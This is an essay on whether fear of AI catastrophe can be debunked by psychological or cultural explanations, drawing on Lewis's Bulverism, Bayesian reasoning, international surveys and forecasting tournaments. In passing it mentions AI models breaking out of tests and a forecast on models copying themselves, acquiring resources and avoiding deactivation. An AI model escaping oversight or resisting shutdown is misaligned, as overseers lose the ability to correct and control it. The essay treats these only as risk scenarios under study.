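Critics often explain why someone holds a belief without first asking whether it is false. C. S. Lewis found this so common in the 1940s that he named it "Bulverism", after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, the five-year-old Ezekiel hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," although the claim is true and can be checked with a ruler. According to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), the boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument", since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and then explain the error.

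Lewis accepted psychological explanations of a mistaken belief, but only after someone had shown on logical grounds that the arguments for it fail. By that rule, it is fair to ask why so many readers believed Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s, because the decade passed without it. Nobody can yet ask the same about pessimism over AI without first showing what is wrong with the arguments for it.

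An online essay, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, comes close to Bulverism. It likens people who expect an AI catastrophe to patients with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or bipolar mania, and suggests that anxious readers limit their worrying to 15 to 30 minutes a day. Its main argument against the danger itself is that the danger is hypothetical. Yet the essay accepts that people in the Cold War feared something real. Some of them were presumably paranoid or obsessive too, so a diagnosis can't distinguish a sound fear from an unsound one. The essay rightly distinguishes the two by the evidence for each danger.

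The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of inferring that a claim is true or false simply from where it came from. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used the name in 1934, but the temptation to reason this way is much older. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, illustrates it with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. This makes the Greeks' human-looking gods seem like a product of vanity, but it doesn't follow that the gods look like something else.

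Also in the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made much the same distinction between cause and justification, calling them the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". He did so in a book he wrote in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan reports that he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. She adds that if Reichenbach was right, this history has no philosophical interest.

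### When a cause does discredit a belief

The origin of a belief sometimes matters a great deal, as the coin shows. Kahane's general rule is that people are no longer justified in holding a belief once they learn that an "off track" process explains why they hold it, meaning a process that doesn't tend to lead people to the truth. His examples of off-track influences include self-interest, vanity and pessimism. A doting mother would admire her son just as much if he did the opposite of what he does, so we learn little about him from her praise.

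Kahane's first premise, about what explains the belief, is harder to establish than it looks. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity. An irrelevant cause discredits a belief only if it excludes any influence that would have led the person to the truth.

Kahane tests the idea on a theory about Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. The disease may have given him his views on alienation. But it might only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe, or it might have given him the belief and then led him to look for reasons, some of them good. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which an influence that doesn't track the truth shapes the reasons as well as the belief.

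Similarly, an engineer might start reading about AI out of anxiety and then spend ten years studying how developers train it. To debunk her 20% estimate of the risk, a critic would have to show that anxiety, rather than what she learned, still keeps it high. The critic could be right, since clever people are good at defending what they already think, but pointing out that she is anxious would not be enough to show it.

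According to Kahane, critics in the humanities and social sciences often put forward a surprising hypothesis about the causes of a view, treat it as established, and conclude that the view is discredited. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly objects to philosophers who tell a story that would challenge a belief if the story were true, without showing that it is true. The theory that climate fear was really a fear of smartphones has this weakness.

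Kahane also distinguishes whether someone's belief is justified from whether it could be justified. A vain man may defend a claim from bad motives and still find a good argument for it. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know whether the argument is good, whoever makes it.

Debunking is strongest where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Kahane is writing about ethics, where this happens often, but estimates of AI risk are also vulnerable to debunking because they have so little data behind them, and this includes very low estimates such as one in a million.

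### What else the believer knows

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it, as fallout was in the 1950s. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. "You're only worried because you read about AI models breaking out of tests" is the same type of explanation, and the worried person can accept it without giving up the worry.

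Other causes remove the support for a belief. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) gives the example of Charlotte, who sees a red book on a laboratory table. Her chemistry teacher, whom she trusts, tells her that a red light is making everything on the table look red. Unless she has some other reason to think the book is red, she should stop believing it, but the book could still be red. If social mood works like that light, it makes every powerful technology look deadly, including any that really are deadly.

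Charlotte could keep her belief if she had bought the book herself in daylight. Srinivasan's general point is that facts about where a belief came from are only part of the evidence, and the rest can outweigh them. In Srinivasan's example, Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. On Mary's word alone the chance that Liz is there is 50%, but you have just seen Liz in Oxford, so the chance is much lower.

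Showing that people would believe in the danger even if it were unreal is also not enough to discredit their belief. You would believe you had hands even if you were a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false sensations. If that alone discredited a belief, hardly anyone would know anything. Srinivasan thinks a better objection is that the person's method, such as guessing or hallucinating, could easily have led to a false belief in circumstances much like the actual ones.

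People can disagree about what method produced a belief. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination. She replies that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, with help from feminist theory. The critic answers that calling this a better method assumes that feminism is true. People could have the same dispute about AI risk. A critic might say that a believer absorbed her friends' fears, while the believer says that she followed an argument about how developers train AI systems. They can't settle which description is fair without deciding whether the argument is good.

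For reasons like these, Srinivasan counts herself and White among the philosophers who doubt there is a general principle by which a belief's suspicious origins show that the believer doesn't know it. Their doubts matter most for moral, religious and philosophical beliefs, which there is no agreed way to check, but predictions about technology can partly be checked. If forty of the fifty forecasts made by some method were wrong, a critic can object to the method without assuming anything about whether its next forecast is true.

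### How much alarm is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can show how much a successful debunking takes away:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(alarm)

The left-hand side is the chance that the danger is real, given that the public is alarmed. Suppose you put the chance of a real danger at 5% before considering the alarm. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what you know, the danger would then be real in 50 and absent in the other 950.

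Now suppose that the public would become alarmed with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. People are alarmed in 45 of the 50 dangerous worlds and in 760 of the 950 safe ones. The danger is real in 45 of these 805 worlds, or about 5.6%, so learning that people are alarmed barely raises the probability of danger from its initial 5%.

If people are harder to frighten, and the probability of alarm without danger is only 0.2, then people are alarmed in 190 of the safe worlds. Your chance of being in a dangerous world is now 45 out of 235, or about 19%.

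| Chance of alarm if the danger is real | Chance of alarm if it is not | Chance of danger, given alarm | Chance of danger, given calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3% | 17% |

Someone at 19% who discovers that people would have panicked anyway should go back to roughly 5%. She has no reason to go to zero, because the original 5% rested on other evidence. If her other evidence supported 30%, she should go back to 30%. (She does need to make sure that the starting figure didn't also come from alarmed newspaper articles, or she will have counted the same alarm twice.)

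If people are equally likely to panic whether or not a danger is real, neither alarm nor calm is evidence about it, so the lull in fear of AI in 2025 and early 2026 was no sign of safety. In a society that panics at almost anything, calm can be more informative than alarm. If the chance of alarm is 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.8 when it is not, alarm raises a 5% probability of danger only to about 5.6%, while calm lowers it to about 2.6%.

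Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, ask whether a stronger argument would work, in which the cause of a belief tends to produce false beliefs. They write about religion, but the last row of the table applies the idea to alarm. In that row, people panic over harmless inventions and feel no alarm about lethal ones, so panic is mildly reassuring, lowering the 5% only to 1.3%. Those who explain fear by social mood rarely make this stronger claim. Frank Furedi, for instance, argues that how frightened people are has little to do with the danger, which would make fear uninformative but not reassuring.

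All the probabilities in the table are invented, and the existing lists of failed predictions are too selective to supply real ones.

### The same argument against optimism

A person who puts existential risk at one in 10,000 also has a temperament, a culture and a set of biases. He may find the idea of progress comforting, have never seen a catastrophe on that scale, or own shares in an AI company. All of this would be just as true of him if the danger were real. If he has no good reasons apart from these, his low estimate is unjustified, but again it doesn't follow that it is false.

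This is the symmetry objection to debunking, and the blogger Scott Alexander has made it at least twice. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) argues that everyone is biased all the time, so anyone can use bias to dismiss anyone. For example, a liberal could ignore Alexander's arguments because well-off straight white men tend to be conservative. He later applied the point to AI on Astral Codex Ten. If a critic says that people worry too much, someone can reply that people ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Working out which bias to correct for is then as hard as the original question.

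Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolutionary explanations to undermine the common-sense belief that we owe more to our own families than to strangers, but they exempt their own belief that everyone's good counts equally. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if such explanations undermine the first belief, they would undermine the second almost as easily, and that any defence which saved utilitarianism would also save common-sense morality.

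Critics of AI doom are in a similar position when they treat a low estimate as the default once they have explained away the high one. A low estimate is also a claim about the world and needs support. Explaining away both estimates doesn't make the chance 50% either, since that figure would need support too. People would then have to rely on what they know about the technology, past accidents and how well governments cope.

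Some people will want to exempt themselves by saying they happened to meet the right friends or read the right books, and they may be correct. Srinivasan gives the example of William Paley, who believed that the apparent design in nature was real and died four years before Darwin was born. Anyone who knows better today is lucky to have been born later. But a person who trusts an estimate they would have rejected in a different job or city has to assume they were similarly lucky, and their opponents can assume the same about themselves.

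### When one side has more to answer for

The symmetry objection shows that both sides are open to debunking, but not that they are equally vulnerable. Suppose two people disagree about engineered pandemics. The pessimist has a table of laboratory accidents that anyone can check. The optimist says that humanity has always survived and that he can't imagine it ending that way. Explaining their views by their temperaments would weaken the pessimist's case a little and the optimist's a lot. The reverse would be true if the optimist had the table and the pessimist had only a sense of dread.

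People can also differ in how much money or reputation they have at stake. A researcher whose shares will be worth millions if customers think AI is safe has more at stake than a colleague on a fixed salary. People are more credible when they speak against their own interests. If that researcher warns of disaster, or the director of a charity that campaigns about AI risk says the risk is small, self-interest is a poor explanation of what they say.

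A person's own bad record is a further reason to discount their predictions. If a forecaster has predicted five famines and none happened, we have grounds to doubt his methods. His failures count for much less against a virologist who uses different methods and has never forecast a famine. Critics miss this distinction when they lump together everyone who ever predicted disaster, and their opponents miss it when they lump together everyone who ever told the public not to worry.

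### Beliefs taken on trust

Most people who think AI might destroy humanity heard it from somebody else and have not worked through the arguments. This is an ordinary way to form a belief. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) begins with the observation that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. Srinivasan believes that Paris is the capital of France because someone taught her that, and her belief still counts as knowledge.

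A shopkeeper who fears AI because prominent scientists do may have no independent argument, but her fear isn't therefore just a mood. Whether it is justified depends on whether the scientists are reliable and whether she would have noticed if they weren't. A critic who wants to debunk her fear has to examine the scientists she relies on. The critic's case may be easier if the shopkeeper chose those scientists because they were the most frightening and ignored equally qualified people who were calm.

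Following the chain back also shows how many independent sources there are. Suppose a researcher would give a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. One such warning raises the probability of danger from 5% to 19%, as in the earlier example. A second researcher who independently reached the same conclusion would raise it to about 52%. If the second researcher only repeated the first, it would stay at 19%, even if a thousand others did the same.

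Lewis's rule works best for people who can check the argument for themselves. Specialists can read a technical argument and look for the faulty step, so they have little excuse for discussing its author's psychology instead. A shopkeeper who can't assess the argument has to decide whom to trust, so the motives and past mistakes of the people who warn or reassure her are relevant evidence.

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, Levy suggests distinguishing serious belief in an apocalypse from enjoyment of the idea by looking at the quality of the evidence people cite and at what they do. In a May 2012 poll, one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar would reset. Few of them took out large loans they expected never to repay. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence under scrutiny from well-funded sceptics, and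 some have decided not to have children because of what they expect.

Levy accepts that a taste for doom should make us somewhat wary of predictions of doom, but he argues that it explains the public's interest far better than it explains the scientists' conclusions. He also thinks it matters how many experts accept a prediction. Relatively few were convinced by Ehrlich, and almost none predicted a new ice age in the 1970s, despite the popular story that they did.

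Levy's test of behaviour is better at detecting sincerity than truth. A few Millerites, members of an American movement that expected Christ's return in the 1840s, seem to have abandoned their businesses, although their belief was false. Levy replies that few people act this way without good evidence, which is plausible for a large profession but less so for a small group whose members know each other. He thinks it is probably too soon to say whether the experts who warn about AI are responding to good evidence. Some have since given up well-paid jobs over their concerns, which suggests that they are sincere.

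### Evidence for and against each premise

Each premise makes a claim that researchers could test, at least in part.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, culture or bias causes high estimates | Equally well-informed people give different estimates depending on temperament or country, and estimates rise when experimenters make people anxious | Estimates follow what people know about the technology and barely change with mood |
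| The estimates would be high even without a real danger | Alarm is as strong over harmless technologies as over harmful ones, and ignores good and bad news | Alarm rises after accidents and eases after reassuring tests |
| Believers have no good independent reasons | They keep the same estimate when their reasons fail, or all rely on one source | Specialists with different backgrounds reach similar estimates separately, and their predictions about the technology come true |

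The same tests apply to low estimates, with calm in place of alarm.

An attempt to change how threatening people found a pandemic by influencing their general beliefs failed, which is modest evidence against the first premise. Alarm about AI has risen and fallen with events, which is evidence against the second, though people may still overreact to those events.

The third premise is the hardest to support, at least when applied to specialists. A critic has to show what is wrong with each of their reasons for a high estimate. If the critic succeeds, the specialists' case has already failed on its merits, and the critic needs psychology only to explain why they found it convincing.

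## Belief in progress and public attitudes to AI

If culture causes high risk estimates, people with different values should fear different things even when they know the same facts. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people can't worry about every danger, so they pick out the ones that fit their view of how society should work. Douglas still thought the dangers were real, even when people blamed them on someone unpopular.

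### The cultural theory of risk

The theory sorts people by how far they think rank and rules should govern behaviour, and by how closely they think people should belong to a group. Hierarchists want a strong group with clear ranks. Egalitarians want the group without the ranks, and individualists want neither. Fatalists feel bound by rules that other people make, and have no group that could help them change the rules. (This is fatalism about life in general, which is broader than the belief that nobody can avert a catastrophe.)

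The theory predicts that egalitarians will readily see danger in AI, because it makes a few companies rich and powerful. It also predicts that individualists will doubt warnings about AI, because acting on them would mean more government control of business, and that hierarchists will trust AI in the hands of established institutions but worry about others getting it.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed survey questions to measure these values and proposed a psychological mechanism he called cultural cognition. People tend to accept evidence that supports what their group believes, partly because disagreeing can damage their relationships within it. A rancher whose neighbours all scorn climate science could lose friends by defending it, while his own opinion has no effect on the climate.

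The theory's predictions about AI depend on which uses of AI people have in mind. An egalitarian might welcome AI as a free tutor for poor children, and an individualist might fear it as a tool of state surveillance. Unless researchers specify those uses in advance, the theory can fit almost any result.

### An American test before ChatGPT

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about AI in general and about uses such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. They also measured respondents' individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, which is distrust of new technology and the people who develop it. All four values helped to predict attitudes to AI, and a statistical model that included them fitted the answers better than one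 without them.

This supports the theory, but less strongly than it seems to. The techno-scepticism scale measured whether people agreed that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who already feared AI would probably agree, so the scale partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain. In their model, the researchers also assumed that values shape views of AI and never the reverse, because the public heard too little about AI for it to change anyone's values. That was sensible in 2021 but is much less so now.

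They also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in computing or a related field. The students supported the use of AI much more strongly than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also more egalitarian and less individualistic than the public, which on a simple reading of the theory should have made them warier of AI. But they were less techno-sceptical and knew more about AI, and either difference could explain their enthusiasm.

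### Optimism about science

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, October 2026) is a far larger study of answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, family and much else. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of the 33,803 people who chose an answer said good. Another was whether science and technology make the world better or worse, which is close to a direct measure of a person's outlook on progress.

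Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's answer about AI from 287 other items in the survey data. They evaluated it by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who called AI good than to a randomly chosen person who called it bad. Guessing would give an AUC of .5, and a perfect model would score 1.

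The model scored .769, and belief that science and technology improve the world was by far its strongest predictor. The researchers also built ten models for each country, using different random portions of the data. In 20 of the 24 countries, this belief was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the country's models. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, met that threshold in only five countries.

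Yet removing the question about science and technology lowered the score only to .747. Other answers carry some of the same information, which partly makes up for the loss. People's judgments of AI also depend on many things besides their outlook on progress. Even the full model put almost a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

The researchers then tested whether broad worldviews divide people over AI. They sorted respondents into eleven profiles by values and social position, without using the answers about AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among secular people who were liberal about private life but had less confidence in institutions. However, the share did not rise consistently with secularism. It was 60–61% in three other religious profiles and 54% in a highly secular and cosmopolitan one.

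Differences between the profiles explained only 0.70% of the variation in people's answers. Two people picked at random from the whole sample would disagree about AI 48.9% of the time, compared with 48.6% for two people from the same profile. The share of variation explained always looks small for yes-or-no answers. If half a population were 47% favourable and the other half 67% favourable, that large gap would explain only 4% of the variation. But 0.70% is small even by this standard, and the figure stayed at about 1% or less when the researchers rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers of people from each country.

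In nine of the eleven profiles, people who were more optimistic about science were clearly more likely to call AI good. In those nine, a one standard deviation difference in optimism, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more optimistic than five-sixths of people in their country, was associated with a difference of 4.7 to 16.6 percentage points. The link was strongest in the highly secular and cosmopolitan profile, which is especially common in Canada and Sweden.

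The cultural explanation that people judge AI by their general outlook on progress fits these findings much better than cultural theory does. Cultural theory expects people who share a view of society to share fears, but whether someone is a devout traditionalist or a secular liberal hardly predicts whether they think AI is good. However, Flanders and Nungsari did not use Douglas and Wildavsky's own categories, which might do better.

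Even so, an outlook on progress can also rest on evidence. A woman may think science improves the world because vaccines protected her children, and it is reasonable to expect more of a new technology if earlier ones turned out well.

### Has AI become a political badge?

A defender of cultural theory could say that it is too early to test the theory on AI. Kahan's mechanism depends on groups having already taken sides, and most have not done so on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI, but seeing AI as a high risk did. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports a link between ideology and expectations about AI and inequality in only eight of the 28 countries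 where it measured ideology.

This defence implies that if political parties come to oppose each other over AI, their supporters' views of its dangers will diverge, even among people who know the same facts. If those views have not diverged after several years of party conflict, cultural cognition will explain little about attitudes to AI.

### Which belief comes first

A correlation between optimism about science and a good opinion of AI has several possible causes. People who have long been optimistic about science may extend that optimism to AI. Experience with AI could also change people's views of technology in general. For example, a translator who has lost most of her work to AI may decide that technology makes the world worse. By 2024, AI was so prominent that many survey respondents may have thought of ChatGPT when asked about "science and technology". A third factor, such as a good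 education, a secure job or a cheerful temperament, may also influence both answers.

The placement of the questions may strengthen the link between the answers. They are numbered 118 and 121, so many people probably answered them within a minute or two of each other and may have tried to be consistent.

Flanders and Nungsari interviewed each person only once, and they describe their results as associations, not effects. A better study would ask the same people about both science and AI every year. If outlook comes first, people who were optimistic about science in one year should become more favourable to AI in the next. If attitudes to AI come first, people who become less favourable to AI should later become less optimistic about science. Experiments that try to change people's outlook could also help, although a similar attempt with the threat of a pandemic failed.

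### What the polls ask

Polls can suggest that the world is worried or hopeful about AI, depending on the question. On 17 September 2026, Pew reported that in 34 of 37 countries, people were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Five days later, Gallup published a survey that *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarised as showing more optimism than concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

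Both results can be true, because people can like a technology and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Pew's main question asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (the wording in Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*) makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Many people answer equally both. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) gives separate medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries.

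Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, uses a spring 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with each statement in a list, so the same person could report being both nervous and hopeful about AI.

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2024–25 (Flanders and Nungsari) | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | 57% of those who chose said good |
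| Ipsos, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | 59% agreed |
| Ipsos, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" | 52% agreed |
| Pew, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | More concerned, more excited, or both equally? | More concerned: 40% in high-income countries, 31% in middle-income ones |
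| Pew, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Will AI lead to fewer or more jobs over 20 years? | Fewer: 55% in high-income countries, 36% in middle-income ones |

Wording matters just as much in survey questions about policy. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, 58% of people thought it more important to advance science and medicine through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies, and they chose those that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than those that did the reverse. Many people presumably care more about their own safety than about protecting an industry.

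Polls like those in the table measure general unease about AI and are poor evidence about who gives a high estimate of extinction risk. None of the questions in the table is about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. A nurse may expect AI to eliminate half the jobs in her hospital and still find talk of extinction absurd. China is among the countries most excited about AI in the Ipsos data, yet the Chinese participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues gave a median estimate of extinction risk no lower than the Americans'.

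### Why countries differ

Optimism about science does not explain why people in some countries view AI more favourably than people in others. Flanders and Nungsari found the highest share of favourable answers, 66%, in a group of four countries, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where people were the least optimistic about science. Within this group, optimism about science had no clear link with views of AI. In a group that included Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, the link was strong but the favourable share was lower, at 61%. This may be partly because fewer people in the first group had heard of AI, and those who had an opinion may have been unusually well educated or well connected.

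Another explanation is the fatigue account, on which people in stagnant economies should be more worried than people in growing ones. North Americans and Europeans are indeed more nervous and less excited about AI than people in much of Asia. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India, and suggest that people there may put more weight on economic growth.

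But Thailand's economy has grown slowly for years, and Thais are among the most enthusiastic people in the Ipsos survey. Growth explains changes over time even less well. The share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, although Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024. India recorded the largest rise in nervousness of any country, 14 points in a year, while its economy was growing fast. Pew compared countries by income per person, not growth, and found that income was only weakly related to whether people felt concerned or excited, but more closely related to their expectations about jobs and inequality.

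Trust in government could help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries, because people who expect the authorities to control a technology have less reason to fear it. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest figure in the survey. However, people who like AI may be more willing to believe that their government can handle it, so their trust could result from their optimism.

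Survey results on trust also differ. In the Ipsos survey, 67% of Chileans, 66% of Colombians and 61% of Peruvians trusted their governments to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that roughly 40% or less did in all three countries a year later. Trust may have fallen, but the difference may also come from sampling, because Ipsos recruits people online, and online samples in less wealthy countries tend to include too many educated city-dwellers. The same bias may explain some of the enthusiasm that Ipsos finds in those countries.

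A third explanation is that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. According to Pew Research Center, a median of 50% of people in high-income countries had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 27% in middle-income ones. People who know little about a technology often have no opinion of it, which explains part of the gap between rich and poorer countries. In middle-income countries, a median of 34% were unsure what AI would do to jobs. If we leave out the unsure, the shares who expect fewer jobs become roughly 70% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income ones, so a sizeable gap remains.

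People who have heard more about AI are not always more worried about it, though. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) shows that adults under 35 had heard more about AI than those over 50 in all 36 countries where Pew could compare them, but the older group was generally more likely to be mainly concerned, while the younger group more often had mixed feelings. Using AI may also affect people differently from reading about it. In a University of Melbourne survey that Stanford HAI cites, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was high. That survey was also online, so it has the same weakness as the Ipsos survey.

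Young people's views are changing too fast for a stable national culture to explain. The share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while it held steady or fell among older Americans. Among Swedes under 35, the share rose from 24% to 45% in a single year. Worry about finding a first job is a more likely cause than a change in worldview. Young adults in both countries have reason to worry if employers are using AI for junior work.

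### What headlines about catastrophe do

News coverage is another way culture could shape fear of AI, and experiments can test its effect directly. Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract the public from the harm AI already does and so benefit the companies responsible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

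Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read that AI threatened humanity's existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

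Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias and job losses. The experiments did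 not cover legislators or journalists, who have less time and may have to choose which danger to work on.

A quarter of a point is a modest effect, but people see far more than five headlines in a year. The effect might build up with repetition or wear off within a day, and Hoes and Gilardi did not question participants again.

The experiment also does not show whether the headlines biased people or informed them, since the news that some scientists fear extinction is itself evidence of the risk. Researchers could test which happened by showing some people well-founded warnings and others baseless ones. If both raised concern equally, the critics who attribute the fear to media coverage would have a much stronger case.

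## Why experts disagree about the danger

A few headlines can shift a newspaper reader's opinion of AI, but people who have studied AI for years have already heard most of the arguments. Sharing information should bring experts closer to agreement if they disagree only because some of them lack it, but should change little if outlook or temperament divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has run two projects that help test this.

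### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They included specialists in these fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

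*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

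Superforecasters and experts often agreed about the near future, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. For example, they differed by only five years on when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with superforecasters expecting it in 2035 and experts in 2030.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worry. Scott Alexander wrote that many participants hadn't really encountered it before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably not enough. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

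### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these critics. In April and May 2023 it paid 22 people to spend eight weeks on AI alone. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring their views closer.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the results don't show how common either view is among experts.

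Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes a populous but permanently miserable world.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

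By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Only part of these small changes came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, saw little real-world evidence for the theory and expected people to notice the danger in time. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought controlling advanced AI was an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies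 careless.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong, so each group thought the outcome the other expected would require many unlikely steps.

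The groups also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people might survive in remote places.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

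### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates of existential risk by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if the event happened.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

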